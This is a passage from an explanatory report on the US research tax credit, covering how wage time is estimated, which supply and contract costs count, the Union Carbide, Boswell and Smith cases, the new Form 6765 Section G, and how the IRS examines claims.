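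The IRS has reason to be suspicious of such estimates because executives are highly paid. For someone who earns $1 million, each additional percentage point of research time adds $10,000 to the claim, until at 80% the whole salary counts and the last $200,000 is added at once. In *Shami*, a 2012 case, a company claimed part of the pay of its chief executive and a vice president. Neither had extensive technical training, and witnesses contradicted each other about what research the two had done. The Tax Court refused to estimate how much time they had spent on research.

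According to the IRS guide, higher-level research managers may do some research or direct supervision, but this is "usually only a minor fraction" of their work. A later safe harbour for companies with audited accounts caps how much of the managers' pay these companies can include.

The guide also tells examiners not to decide whether someone's pay counts solely from a job title or description. An executive who does research is therefore not ruled out automatically, and a company cannot count someone just for having the title "research scientist". Technical qualifications are not conclusive either. In *Suder*, the court did not object to counting a small percentage of the pay of quality assurance and shipping staff who had helped with product development. Examiners can still use job descriptions to decide whom to check, and the guide directs them towards people who seem to work in administration,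 manufacturing or marketing.

The cases support the companies' view that an executive can be a researcher, but they give less support to the idea that obvious technical involvement is enough. Robert, like Suder and the Fudims, had a patent to his name, and the Tax Court considered his testimony about his role corroborated. But the Fudims had estimated their time on qualified services, while the figure for Robert covered product development in general.

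### How companies divide up staff time

A company's financial accounts show what it paid its staff but rarely link that pay to particular activities, so companies use other records to do this. The IRS's *Briefing Paper on Taxpayer Approaches to Capturing Costs for the Research Credit* (2004) compares three approaches.

Under project accounting, a company records costs against each project as it incurs them. An examiner who has checked that the system is reliable can look at each project's activities and costs together. If a project fails the tests, the examiner removes the costs recorded against it.

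Cost-centre accounting records which part of the company spent the money, usually by department. A department may work on one product, many products or only part of one. The system is simpler to run, but the company may later have to separate qualifying work from other work within a department, or combine several departments' records to show what it spent on one product.

In the third approach, which the IRS calls a hybrid, the company multiplies a department's total wages by the percentage of time that managers believe its staff spent on research. It then describes the research projects separately, without showing how much of the pay went to each one.

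Suppose a department's engineers earn $1.5 million in total. Their manager estimates that they spent 70% of their time on research, so the company claims $1,050,000 and describes five projects. An examiner accepts four and rejects the fifth. If the company had used project accounting, the examiner could subtract the wages recorded for the fifth project. But under the hybrid approach, nobody knows how much of the $1,050,000 was for that project, so any correction would be an estimate.

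The percentages often come from interviews or surveys. The IRS's *Research Credit Claims Audit Techniques Guide (RCCATG)* (2008) describes how the outside advisers who prepare claims may interview employees at various levels or send them questionnaires. The managers who supply the percentages may not have worked in the department during the years in question. Some companies apply a single percentage to a whole department instead of estimating each employee's time.

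Because of the 80% rule, small errors of memory can greatly change the size of a claim. Years later, a manager may not remember whether an engineer spent 75% or 80% of their time on research. If the engineer earns $200,000, the higher answer adds $50,000 to the claim. A survey that asks about each project separately would connect the pay to the projects, but it would still depend on people's memories.

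In practice, the IRS favours project accounting, although the statute requires no particular method and the IRS officially has no preference, accepting any method that suits a company's records and produces results it can audit. Its 2008 guide says that project accounting generally establishes the link between costs and research, but that cost-centre accounting does not always do so. The guide also tells examiners to reject arbitrary and unsupported percentages. The 2004 paper calls the hybrid approach "unauditable".

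The Tax Adviser reports that the IRS proposed a more detailed Form 6765 in September 2023. The form would require companies to divide the wages they claimed for each business component among doing, supervising and supporting research. A company that knows only the total for each department would need further estimates to complete it.

A company with a poor method can still win its case, though. The IRS warned examiners in 2004 that adjustments based only on criticism of a company's method usually had little chance in court or in the agency's own appeals process. In *Suder*, a senior vice president estimated employees' research time, partly by starting from the previous year's percentages and asking whether the employees' roles had changed. The IRS objected that he had no tax or accounting background, but the Tax Court accepted his estimates because he knew the employees' work and testified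 credibly about it.

Time sheets don't guarantee success either. Phoenix Design Group's were too vague to support its claim. Even accurate time sheets show only how long people worked on a project, and the company must still prove that the work was qualified research.

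## Which other costs count, and what if the money would have been spent anyway?

Besides wages, Section 41 lets a company count supplies, computer rental and payments to outside researchers. These costs usually come with an invoice, so they can be easier to prove than an engineer's time. But an invoice does not show whether the company would have bought the same thing without the research. That question matters most when a factory runs an experiment while making goods for sale.

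### Supplies and rented computers

Supplies are tangible property other than land, improvements to land, and anything a company would depreciate, which means deducting its cost gradually over its useful life. Chemicals used up in a laboratory experiment count as supplies, but the laboratory's microscopes do not.

Supplies count only if the company used them "in the conduct of qualified research". The Treasury regulation on research expenses excludes general and administrative costs and "indirect research expenditures", a phrase it doesn't define. Electricity and other utilities usually fall under general costs, so they count only if the research required an extraordinary amount.

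A company cannot count what it paid for computers it owns, because it depreciates them. It can count what it pays to use someone else's computer for qualified research. Under the regulation, this time-sharing qualifies only if another party owns and operates the computer, the computer is off the company's premises, and the company is not its primary user.

The time-sharing rule has no separate provision for cloud computing, so cloud rentals have to meet those conditions too. A company that rents a small share of a provider's data centre should meet them. If it rents a whole cluster of machines for itself, the answer may depend on whether "the computer" means the cluster or the data centre, which the regulation doesn't specify. The rental must also be for research. If a company spends $1 million on cloud services, with $300,000 for testing experimental software and the rest for running its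 finished product, it can count at most $300,000.

### Paying someone else to do the research

A company that hires an outsider to do qualified research can generally count 65% of what it pays, or 75% if it pays a qualified research consortium. The two sides must make their agreement before the research takes place. The company must have a right to the results, though not an exclusive one, and it must owe the money even if the research fails. The regulation gives these examples:

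| Payment | Amount that counts |
|---|---|
| $300 for qualified research, owed whatever the result | $195 |
| $200 owed whatever the result, plus $100 paid because the research succeeded | $130 |
| $400 for a temporary secretary who types up laboratory results | $260 |
| $100 for an outside accountant who keeps the research project's books | Nothing |

A payment to a contractor that depends on success does not count, because the company is buying a result and the contractor bears the risk of failure.

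The 65% applies to the whole payment, including the contractor's overheads and profit. In another of the regulation's examples, a contractor spends $90 on labour, $20 on supplies, $50 on depreciation and $40 on overheads, and adds a $100 fee. The client pays $300 and counts $195 of it. If it had done the work itself at the same cost, it could have counted only the $110 of labour and supplies. The flat percentage is a rough substitute for examining the contractor's accounts.

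### Union Carbide's plant trials

The leading case on research during ordinary production concerns Union Carbide, a manufacturer of chemicals and plastics. On its tax returns, the company claimed research credits of about $14.1 million for 1994 and $4.1 million for 1995, partly for the pay of scientists and engineers at its research centres. The IRS allowed those claims. The company then asked the Tax Court for about $8.4 million more in credits, based on 106 projects in its manufacturing plants. It listed additional research expenses of about $202 million, although some fell in the second half of 1995, when no credit was in force.

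Union Carbide and the IRS agreed to take five of the largest projects to trial. In its 2009 opinion, the Tax Court described them in detail and found that only two were qualified research.

One of these was a test of a chemical treatment for the furnaces at the company's Taft plant in Louisiana. The furnaces broke down petroleum products to make ethylene, a raw material for plastics. Coke, a hard form of carbon, built up inside the furnace tubes, and the plant had to clean it out every 30 to 60 days. Amoco, another chemical company, had developed a treatment that was supposed to prevent the build-up. Union Carbide estimated that a successful treatment could save it $2.4 million a year in cleaning costs and raise revenue by as much as $20 million.

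In November 1994, workers treated four of the six sets of tubes in one furnace and left the other two untreated for comparison. The plant then returned to normal operation. Staff measured the temperature of the tubes every day, instead of every one to three days, and took some readings they did not normally take. The furnace produced its usual amount of ethylene, which Union Carbide sold. The company concluded that the treatment did not reduce coke and dropped it.

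The other qualifying project tested UCAT-J, a new catalyst for making polyethylene. It was more than four times as active as the old catalyst, so the company needed much less of it. The company had tried UCAT-J in a pilot plant, but success there did not guarantee success in its commercial reactors, which were about 825 times larger. It therefore made 19 production runs with the new catalyst. These runs used about as much ethylene and other main ingredients as ordinary runs, and the company used the plastic to fill customers' orders.

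The remaining three projects did not qualify. Union Carbide conceded one of them. Another tested a chemical meant to stop equipment from clogging. The company had claimed $43 million of expenses for it, but the court held that it was not qualified research. The last project was a two-week trial of sodium borohydride. The chemical removed an impurity, but the court found no process of experimentation because the company had not analysed or compared the data afterwards.

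### Why only the extra costs counted

For the two qualifying projects, Union Carbide claimed the full cost of the raw materials the plant processed during the trials. It argued that it had used these materials in research because it could not have tested a furnace treatment or a catalyst without them.

The Tax Court accepted that the trials could not have happened without the raw materials, but it refused to count the cost of those materials. Union Carbide was researching the manufacturing process, which is a separate business component from the product. The raw materials went into a product that the company already knew how to make and would have made anyway. The court allowed only the cost of additional supplies that the research required and pay for work that employees would not otherwise have done.

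Union Carbide identified no additional supplies. It also claimed a percentage of all wages at the polyethylene plant without determining who had worked on the UCAT-J trials or for how long. The court allowed only the pay of two employees who testified about the furnace test. One had spent 45 hours on it at $21 an hour and the other five hours at $20 an hour, for a total of $1,045. According to Mondaq's *US Tax Court Provides Further Guidance on Research Credit Claims*, the five projects accounted for about $55 million of the expenses claimed.

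The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the decision. Judge Korman (2012), in *Union Carbide Corp. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner*, wrote that counting supplies the company would have bought regardless would create "an unintended windfall". He read the words "in the conduct of qualified research" as suggesting that a company must buy the supplies for research. The court also deferred to the IRS's position that a supply cost is "indirect" if the company would have incurred it without the research. Judge Pooler agreed with the result but thought Congress "may well have intended" to credit such supplies and had failed to write the law clearly enough. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2013 (KBKG, *Union Carbide Corporation R&D Tax Credit Case Now Final*).

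### A $10 million run with $400,000 of testing

Suppose a factory is about to spend $10 million making plastic to fill its orders. It decides to try a new catalyst during the run and spends another $400,000 on samples, engineers' time and instruments that it uses up. Assume that the test is qualified research and that all $10.4 million goes to supplies and wages.

The company has $400,000 of research expenses under an incremental rule, which counts only what the research added, and $10.4 million under a full-cost rule, which counts everything used in the run.

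The next table shows what this adds to the company's credit under the simplified formula, assuming the company already has enough other research to use the 14% rate. The first column of results applies if the company has never done such a test. The second applies if it has done an identical test in each of the three previous years, which raises the amount it must subtract.

| Rule | Research expenses | Added credit, first test | Added credit, repeated every year |
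|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | $400,000 | $56,000 | $28,000 |
| Full cost | $10,400,000 | $1,456,000 | $728,000 |

Under the full-cost rule, the credit is larger than the entire cost of the testing, even if the company takes the reduced credit, at 79% of these amounts. A manufacturer could therefore profit by attaching a modest experiment to a large production run, even if it learned nothing useful, and it would gain more from the same experiment if the run were larger. An AI developer's reported safety spending would raise the same problem if it included a training run the developer needed for its product anyway.

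Union Carbide's own records support the view that it was claiming ordinary production costs. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*, which urged the Supreme Court not to take the case, pointed out that the company had not included these costs in its research budget, treated them as research in its annual reports, or claimed the credit for them on its original tax returns.

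The Second Circuit had relied on a 1981 congressional report that described a credit for "incremental" research spending. Union Carbide reasonably argued that "incremental" meant spending above the base amount. If so, the base amount already accounted for money a company would have spent anyway, and the courts were subtracting that money a second time. But the base amount only compares one year's research expenses with a measure of past ones. It cannot separate research from production within the same year, and in the example above it leaves the company with $728,000 a year for repeating a $400,000 test.

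The company also pointed to wages. A machinist who makes part of an experimental model was probably on the payroll already, yet his pay for that work counts, so the company argued that ethylene it would have bought anyway should count too. One answer is that the machinist would not have made that part without the experiment, whereas the plant would have processed the same ethylene and sold the same product. The incremental rule can therefore allow existing employees' pay if the research changed what they did.

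The rule leaves out one real cost of experimenting in a working factory. The UCAT-J runs produced more substandard plastic than usual, which presumably sold for less. Union Carbide's research caused that loss, but lost revenue is not a supply or a wage, so it would not count.

### When the product itself is the experiment

The rules on pilot models, the trial versions of a product at issue in the shipyard case, can lead to the opposite result. A company can count the materials that go into a pilot model, and under the Section 174 regulation, as clarified in 2014, selling the model later does not disqualify the cost. *Research Credit Audits* (Roberson, Donatello and colleagues, 2026) reports that in *George* the Tax Court even allowed the feed for experimental chickens on this basis.

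The factory's claim could therefore differ greatly depending on what it wanted to find out from the $10 million run, even if customers were waiting for the plastic either way. If it was testing a cheaper way to make an existing plastic, *Union Carbide* would limit the claim to $400,000. If it was making a new plastic and needed the whole run to find out whether the design worked, it could argue that the entire batch was a pilot model and claim $10.4 million.

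Product research and process research can be hard to separate within a project. UCAT-J made production cheaper, but it also improved some properties of the plastic. The Tax Court treated the trials as process research partly because Union Carbide had asked it to focus on the process. The plastics were also already in commercial production, so Section 41 would have excluded research on them.

### J.G. Boswell's cotton and tomatoes

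*J.G. Boswell v. Commissioner* concerns where that division falls in farming. Boswell, a group of agricultural companies that grow cotton, tomatoes and other crops, claimed the credit for field trials aimed at improving crop quality and yield. The IRS disallowed most of the credit based on *Union Carbide*.

In 2022 the Tax Court refused to decide the case without a trial. According to Roberson and colleagues, of KPMG's tax practice, the court rejected the IRS's attempt to exclude every cost that a company would have incurred in normal production, even when the research was aimed at the product. The court needed evidence on which experimental trials concerned a product and which concerned only the process. It held the trial in November 2025, and both sides filed their main briefs in March 2026 and replies in April.

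The IRS argues that Boswell's products are the goods it sells, such as cotton lint and tomato paste. Boswell does not sell the plants, so the agency considers research to improve a plant to be research on the process of making lint or paste. The IRS also argues that much of what the company calls research was commercial production.

Boswell replies that a business component can be something a company uses in its own business, and that it uses the plants to produce its crops. It says that its trials compared plants, that the experimental crops were pilot models, and that it kept the trials separate from commercial farming. Boswell also argues that if the court decides some trials were process research, all the supplies it used in them should count.

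The last argument would help manufacturers far beyond agriculture, and two trade associations have filed the *Brief of the National Association of Manufacturers and the American Chemistry Council* in support of it. The brief starts from the statute, which covers "any amount" a company pays for supplies it uses in conducting qualified research. The IRS has agreed that the trials were qualified research, so the associations argue that the only remaining question is whether Boswell used the supplies in them.

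Their brief also notes that utilities count under the regulation only if their cost is extraordinary, while the general rule for supplies has no such condition. It argues that the Treasury could have used the same wording for both if it had wanted to limit all supplies to extra costs. The associations add that the separation of product from process is part of the definition of research and does not determine which expenses count once a company has shown that it did research.

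They also argue that *Union Carbide* rests on outdated law. The Second Circuit had deferred to an interpretation in a brief by the government's lawyers. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court restricted judges' deference to an agency's reading of its own regulations. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to find the best reading of a statute themselves instead of accepting any reasonable reading by an agency. The Department of Justice had anticipated part of this argument in 2013, when it told the Supreme Court that the Second Circuit had found support in the statute before turning to the IRS's interpretation.

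The associations have the stronger argument about the wording, especially given the contrast with utilities, but the IRS is more persuasive about purpose, since a full-cost rule could pay a company more for an experiment than the experiment cost. The Tax Court could avoid choosing between them by deciding that all of Boswell's trials concerned products. It had not ruled by 8 June 2026 and does not appear to have published a decision since.

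### Who took the risk, and who kept the results?

Two companies can also try to claim the credit for the same research. If a client pays an engineering firm to design something new, the client might claim its payment to the firm while the firm claims its engineers' wages. Section 41 addresses this by excluding funded research from the credit.

Whether research is funded depends on the contract. A client that must pay even if the research fails bears the financial risk and has funded the work, but payment due only on success leaves the risk with the researcher and is not funding. For the research to count as unfunded, the researcher must also keep "substantial rights", meaning it can use the results without paying for them. Those rights need not be exclusive, but gaining experience is not enough.

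This rule is the counterpart of the one for contract research, which lets a client count a payment only if it owes the money even if the research fails. Suppose a firm has $11 million of qualifying expenses on a project and its client pays it $10 million. The client has a right to use the results, and the project meets every other condition.

| When the client must pay | Firm's rights to the results | Firm counts | Client counts |
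|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the result | Can use them freely | $1 million | $6.5 million |
| Whatever the result | None | Nothing | $6.5 million |
| Only if the research succeeds | Can use them freely | $11 million | Nothing |
| Only if the research succeeds | None | Nothing | Nothing |

The two companies never both count the same dollar. In the last case, neither counts the research, because the firm has given up its rights to the results and the client pays only if the research succeeds.

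In *Smith v. Commissioner*, decided in June 2026, the court applied these rules to Adrian Smith + Gordon Gill Architecture, a Chicago firm that designs very tall buildings. Its partners claimed credits for 48 projects from 2008 to 2010, and the two sides chose six for trial. The IRS conceded that the work passed all four tests for qualified research, so the dispute was about who had funded it.

One project, Atrium City Tower in Dubai, was a group of three linked towers, the tallest about 1,000 metres high. Judge Weiler (2026), in *Adrian D. Smith and Nancy W. Smith, et al. v. Commissioner*, describes its fixed-price contract, worth about $298 million. The client paid monthly based on how much work the firm had completed, and had to approve each design phase before the next could begin. The firm argued that, because the client could withhold approval, it would be paid only if its research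 succeeded.

In an earlier case, *Fairchild Industries*, the court had accepted an argument like this. But Fairchild's contract contained more than 1,000 pages of technical specifications, and the company had no right to payment until its work met them. The architects had promised to work with the skill and care of a competent consultant. Miller & Chevalier's *Tax Court Denies Taxpayers' Regulatory Challenge But Partially Strikes Down IRS's Application* reports that the Tax Court found that none of the six contracts made payment depend on successful research. An architect who did competent work could be paid even without solving a technical problem.

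The risk of going over budget does not change the answer. In *Geosyntec*, another case that Weiler discusses, an engineering firm had agreed to a maximum price and argued that it would lose money if its costs exceeded that price. The appeals court held that the rule concerns the risk that the research fails, not the risk that the work costs more than expected.

The architects did better on rights. On four projects they had kept copyrights or obtained licences, which the court held was enough. On the other two, KPMG reports, the contracts made project data the client's "absolute property" and required the firm to get written approval before using it elsewhere. The contract for Kingdom Tower, a planned Saudi Arabian skyscraper, contained the same "absolute property" wording.

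The firm therefore gets nothing for two of the projects. For the other four, it can count only its qualified research expenses above what its clients paid. The court did not award any credit, and the firm still has to prove there was an excess. That may be difficult because a client's fee normally covers overheads and profit as well as research wages, so a firm that made money on a project may have no excess.

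The partners also argued that *Loper Bright* had undermined the regulation on funded research, and that "funded" should mean someone had set aside a sum of money for a specific objective. Weiler rejected this argument, partly because the Supreme Court had said in *Loper Bright* that its new approach did not overturn earlier rulings. The IRS could use the same reasoning to defend *Union Carbide*.

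The rule on funded research takes an examiner less work to apply than the four tests do, because most of the evidence is in the contract. It also applies whether or not the client claims its own credit. Even so, the architects and the IRS needed a trial to settle what six contracts meant, and the court ruled more than fifteen years after the firm did the work.

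## How does the IRS examine a claim?

The IRS starts with the form a company filed, then asks to see the records and talk to the people behind the figures. The company in the earlier example had $10 million of qualified research expenses and claimed a credit of $840,000. Suppose it makes industrial pumps and did research on 12 business components, including a deep-well pump, the software that controls its pumps, and a new method of casting metal parts.

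### What the company discloses on Form 6765

Older versions of Form 6765 showed the IRS how much a company had spent on wages, supplies and contract research, but not which projects the money went to. In Section E of the current version, the company also enters its number of business components and how much of the wages it claimed went to its officers. A large figure for officers' wages could lead an examiner to question whether a senior manager's work was qualified research, which was the issue in *Moore*.

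In Section G, a company lists its expenses separately for each business component. The section is optional for tax years that begin before 2026 and mandatory for most claimants after that. Under the IRS instructions, the company identifies each component by the name or code in its own records and classifies it as a product, a process or something else. If the component is software, the company also states whether it is for internal use. It then divides the component's wages among those for doing, supervising and supporting research, and enters the other costs.

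The company lists its components in order of cost until it has covered 80% of its research expenses or reached 50 components. It combines the rest on one line. The main part of the pump maker's Section G might look like this:

| Component | Type | Doing research | Supervising | Supporting | Supplies | Contract research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-well pump | Product | $1,900,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 | $3,200,000 |
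| Control software | Other | $2,200,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $300,000 | $2,900,000 |
| Casting method | Process | $1,200,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 | $0 | $2,100,000 |
| Nine others combined | | $900,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $1,800,000 |

The first three components account for 82% of the expenses, so the company can stop there. A company with hundreds of small projects could stop after 50, even if those 50 covered only 60% of its expenses.

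Small, young companies that apply the credit against their payroll taxes are exempt. So are companies with at most $1.5 million of research expenses and average annual receipts of at most $50 million, but only if they claim the credit on their original return. A company that uses the safe harbour based on audited accounts can enter the amount the safe harbour covers on a single line.

Before contacting the company, an examiner could see from the pump maker's table that the casting method is a process. The examiner could then ask, as in *Union Carbide*, whether the $600,000 of supplies includes metal the factory would have bought anyway. But on an original return, the company does not have to state in Section G what its engineers were uncertain about or which alternatives they tested, so the section cannot show that a project was research.

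### Why claimants object to Section G

The Tax Executives Institute (2025), an association of companies' in-house tax staff, told the IRS that Section G would be expensive to complete and of little use. Some of its members' companies have thousands of business components. In the draft instructions, the IRS estimated that the whole form would take about 18 hours, including recordkeeping and learning the rules. The institute called this unrealistic and noted that the estimate seemed unchanged from earlier versions of the form.

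The institute also doubted that the IRS could use the information to choose which claims to examine, because a project's name may not show whether the work is highly innovative or only combines existing technology. It expected companies to choose the most favourable software category whenever they had a reasonable argument for it. Many IRS staff who could see the form also lack security clearance, which is a problem for companies doing classified defence research.

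Dividing wages among doing, supervising and supporting research is particularly contentious. The institute argues that the law treats the three alike, so a company should not have to report them separately. It is right that moving a dollar from one category to another does not change the credit. But the regulation defines each category differently, and a company that cannot say which definition an employee's work meets may struggle to show that the pay qualifies for the credit.

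David Hudson, a senior adviser at the IRS, has doubts about the form too. In March 2026, he asked whether companies without suitable records would improvise figures of little use to the agency. *IRS R&D Credit Form Needs Better Fit With Taxpayer Expectations* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026), by two advisers at the accounting firm Baker Tilly, quotes him and reports that more than 100 research credit practitioners interpreted several of the form's questions differently when they discussed it.

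The institute's criticism is strongest on selecting claims to examine, since the IRS can tell little from a name and a dollar amount about whether work was experimental. Section G could be more useful once an examination has started, because it makes a company commit to a figure for each large project. If an examiner rejects the casting method, they can remove the $2.1 million the company stated for it. Hudson's concern still applies, because if the company made up the division among projects to fill in the form, that figure is only another estimate.

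Hudson also said that Section G was "still being evaluated" and might change again, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Mulling Tweak to Panned R&D Tax Credit Form Requirement* (2026). In November, Hehle still described Section G as mandatory for 2026 returns and warned that most accounting firms' spreadsheets and interviews were not designed for it (*Section G Retires the Year-End R&D Credit Study*, 2026).

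### Which claims the IRS selects

For several years the IRS has used software to look for unusual patterns in tax returns. Roberson and colleagues expect it to look for research credits that rise sharply while revenue and staff numbers do not, or research expenses that are an unusually large share of total wages or revenue for the industry. A first claim from an old company whose products and operations have not changed could also attract attention.

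These signs help the IRS decide which returns to look at first, but they don't prove that a claim is wrong. For example, the pump maker's expenses are 25% above its three-year average. That might look suspicious if its sales were flat, but the company could have hired engineers to replace an ageing product.

### From the opening meeting to the engineers

The 2005 audit guide recommends that examiners check the calculation first, then whether each type of expense is eligible, and only then whether the activities were qualified research, followed by the base years and the records. An examiner following this order can find arithmetic errors and ineligible costs before anyone has to judge the engineering. The IRS calls the guide's contents suggestions, not an official statement of the law.

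The examiner holds an opening meeting with the company and its advisers. The IRS suggests asking who prepared the calculation, how they arrived at the expenses, what records support them, and whether anyone made those records during the research. The examiner then sends written requests for documents. The guide recommends obtaining the following material, which can expose different kinds of error:

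| What the examiner asks for | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Calculations for the current and base years | Totals that do not match the form, or a change in what the company counts |
| The legal standard the company applied | A mistake that affects the whole claim, such as counting all product development |
| Employee surveys, with their instructions and the answers | Whether staff knew what qualified research meant when they estimated their time |
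| Background files from the company's consultant | Facts and estimates missing from the consultant's final report |
| Any analysis of the risks in the claim | Which parts the company or its adviser thought might fail |
| A tour of laboratories and factories | Whether the work and equipment match the written descriptions |

Many companies base their claim on a credit study, a report usually written by an outside consultant that identifies the qualifying projects and calculates the credit. These studies often fill several binders, and the IRS tells examiners not to rely on them alone. According to the guide, the binders generally fail to prove the expenses and contain a lot of irrelevant material. The consultant's unpublished files and risk analyses can be far more useful, although the company may argue that legal privilege protects them.

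Examiners can also check the claim by interviewing the technical staff who did the work. The engineers on the casting method could explain what they did not know at the start, which alternatives they compared, and when the factory adopted the result. If they say they only followed a supplier's instructions, the examiner has reason to doubt that there was any experimentation, even if the credit study describes some.

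An accountant may be able to confirm that the casting work cost $2.1 million but not whether its outcome was uncertain. For technical projects, the guide therefore suggests bringing in an IRS engineer, preferably one who knows the technology and the industry. Computer specialists can extract payroll data and help assess software, and the IRS has sometimes paid outside experts in industries such as pharmaceuticals and aerospace.

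Examiners now seem to use AI for routine parts of this work. Roberson and colleagues say that IRS agents are gaining access to programs that help draft document requests and reports, so companies should expect more detailed questions. Companies also use AI to write project descriptions, and examiners have become wary of descriptions that repeat the same wording across projects or don't match the original technical records.

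### From a proposed adjustment to court

Suppose the IRS engineer finds that the casting method was already working well enough for commercial use before the tax year began. All $2.1 million of its expenses would then be ineligible, leaving $7.9 million. If nothing else changed, the credit would be:

14% × ($7.9 million − $4 million) = $546,000

The examiner would propose reducing the credit by $294,000. But the base years matter here too. If the company had counted an average of $1.5 million a year of similar ineligible work in the previous three years, it would have to remove that as well. Its average would fall from $8 million to $6.5 million, and its credit would be:

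14% × ($7.9 million − $3.25 million) = $651,000

The reduction is then $189,000. A company can therefore challenge the calculation behind an adjustment as well as the finding about its research.

The examiner normally sets out the facts, the legal reasons and the amount in writing, and the company can reply with more evidence. If the two sides agree on most of the facts but are deadlocked on an issue, they can try fast-track settlement, a form of mediation. Since 2025 they have been able to use it for one issue and leave others unresolved. Roberson and colleagues find that examiners increasingly encourage this, partly because ordinary appeals have become slow. A settlement does not guarantee that the IRS will examine later years less closely.

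A company can otherwise take the dispute to the IRS's Independent Office of Appeals, which did not conduct the examination. Appeals officers can consider each side's chances in court and settle for part of the credit. If the two sides do not settle, the company can ask an Appeals officer who has not worked on the case to mediate.

The last step is court. After the IRS issues a formal notice that more tax is due, the company generally has 90 days to petition the Tax Court, where it can contest the tax before paying it. It can instead pay the tax and sue for a refund in a federal district court or the Court of Federal Claims. A trial adds sworn testimony and cross-examination, which can show whether the people who estimated research time knew what the engineers were doing.

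### Extra rules for refund claims

After filing its tax return, a company may decide that it should have claimed a credit, or a larger one. If a consultant tells the pump maker that it failed to count $3 million of research spending two years ago, the company can file an amended return and ask for a refund.

In October 2021, IRS lawyers issued a memorandum listing what a company had to supply before the agency would consider such a claim. From January 2022, the company had to identify every business component, all the research activities for each one, the people who performed each activity, and the information each person was trying to discover. It also had to give its total expenses for wages, supplies and contract research.

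The IRS relaxed these rules in June 2024. Companies no longer have to submit the names or the information each person was seeking with the initial claim, although an examiner can still ask for them. They must still provide the business components, the research activities and the expense totals (IRS, 2025). If a claim is incomplete, the company has 45 days to correct it before the IRS makes a final decision. This arrangement lasts until 10 January 2027.

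The form again includes part of what the IRS dropped. It has a column for "information sought to be discovered," which Grant Thornton notes applies only to amended returns. A company now fills in the column for each component, not each person, which is much less work but still requires it to say what the research was for.

### Sampling thousands of projects

A large company may have too many projects to examine individually, so the IRS allows statistical sampling under certain conditions. Suppose a company has 2,000 projects that cost $100 million in total. It selects 150 at random, examines them, and estimates from the results that $60 million of the total qualifies.

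Another random sample would give a somewhat different estimate. Under the IRS's sampling rules, Revenue Procedure 2011-42, the company can claim the full $60 million if the margin of error is no more than 10% of the estimate. If the margin is much larger, the company must subtract it from the estimate. With a margin of $12 million, for example, it could claim only $48 million. The company therefore has a reason to use a larger sample.

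Each project in the sample still has to pass the four tests. The Tax Adviser reports that the IRS has taken this position whether the company or the agency does the sampling.

Section G conflicts with this sampling method because a company must report the components with the most qualified expenses, even if they weren't in the sample. To identify them, it may have to examine projects that sampling was supposed to let it skip. The company must also attach its sampling plan and mark the components it sampled, and the IRS can still reject the sample later.

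Hudson acknowledged the problem in March 2026, saying, "You shouldn't have to go outside your sample." Roberson and colleagues report that the IRS intended to revise the form, but the instructions still contained the conflicting rule in August, and the IRS does not appear to have published a correction since.

The Tax Executives Institute has proposed applying the 80% and 50-component limits only to projects in the sample. This seems reasonable, since those are the projects the company has examined. The IRS would otherwise see fewer of the largest projects, but the company can prevent that by selecting every project above a certain size and choosing randomly among the rest.

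### Settling questions early

Some disputes are easier to resolve before the company files its return, while the staff who did the work are still there and remember it. The research credit regulation lets a company and the IRS agree on which records the company will keep. Such an agreement could settle, for example, whether the pump maker needs weekly time sheets or can rely on monthly project reports, but it would not settle whether the projects were research.

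In a pre-filing agreement, the IRS and a company resolve an issue before the company files its return. The agreement can cover the current tax year and up to four later ones, so it is useful to a company with a large claim for similar research every year. In 2025 the IRS simplified the application process and listed the research credit among the issues likely to be suitable.

Some large corporations can also join the Compliance Assurance Process, in which the IRS reviews tax questions during the year instead of after filing. Applicants complete a detailed questionnaire about their research credit, and can then discuss their records, sampling and internal controls with the agency while they can still change them. If the IRS thinks a proposed survey of engineers is too vague, the company can rewrite it before sending it out.

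This can shorten or eliminate a later audit, but the IRS needs staff to do the work earlier. Roberson and colleagues warn that a lack of resources may delay answers, particularly in complicated cases. The IRS also has an industry issue resolution programme for questions that affect many similar companies. The programme could avoid repeating the same argument in every audit.

### Fewer people to examine claims

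The IRS lost about 27% of its workforce in 2025 through redundancies and resignations. It lost about 26% of its revenue agents, who conduct audits, and 28% of its Appeals staff, according to figures Roberson and colleagues collected from official reports. In March 2025, ProPublica reported that the IRS had eliminated the jobs of 120 of the roughly 260 engineers in its division for large businesses. That would be nearly half of the people best placed to judge whether a big company's project was technically uncertain.

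Roberson and colleagues report that, in their own cases, relatively junior engineers now lead more examinations and often have little experience of the industry concerned, so companies have to spend more time explaining the technology. Examiners therefore depend more on the claimant for the knowledge they need to check its claim.

The same advisers have not seen a meaningful change in the number of examinations, though this is an impression from their practice at KPMG, not an official count. The IRS could also maintain that number while examining each claim less thoroughly. Section G will give the agency's remaining staff more information to process, but they still need technical knowledge to tell whether a component qualifies.

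The IRS has lost another source of expertise on software claims. It used to refer examinations of internal-use software to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, but stopped after cancelling MITRE's contracts in spring 2025. The agency's general audit guide does not cover the internal-use exclusion. Its separate guidelines on experimentation in software, which appear in *Form 6765, Credit for Increasing Research Activities*, date from May 2005.

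## What evidence proves a claim?

A company can do real research and still lose its credit because it cannot prove what it did or what the work cost. Section 41 requires no particular kind of record, as KPMG (2025) points out, but under the regulation a company must keep records "in sufficiently usable form and detail" to show that the expenses it claims are eligible. It can use time sheets, test results, emails or invoices, and add testimony from the people who did the work.

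### The documentation rule of 2001

The Treasury and the IRS once tried to require more. Rules they proposed in 1998 would have made companies record the results of their experiments. Companies objected that genuine industrial experiments do not always produce recorded results. The final rules, published in the Federal Register (2001) on 3 January, instead required records made while the work was being done. Before a project started or in its early stages, a company had to write down the main questions it wanted to answer and what it hoped to learn beyond the common knowledge of its field. The IRS estimated that this would take each of 12,000 companies an average of an hour and a half a year.

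If a company's document also explained why the knowledge would be new, and the company cooperated with the examiner, the IRS would have to prove that the knowledge was already common.

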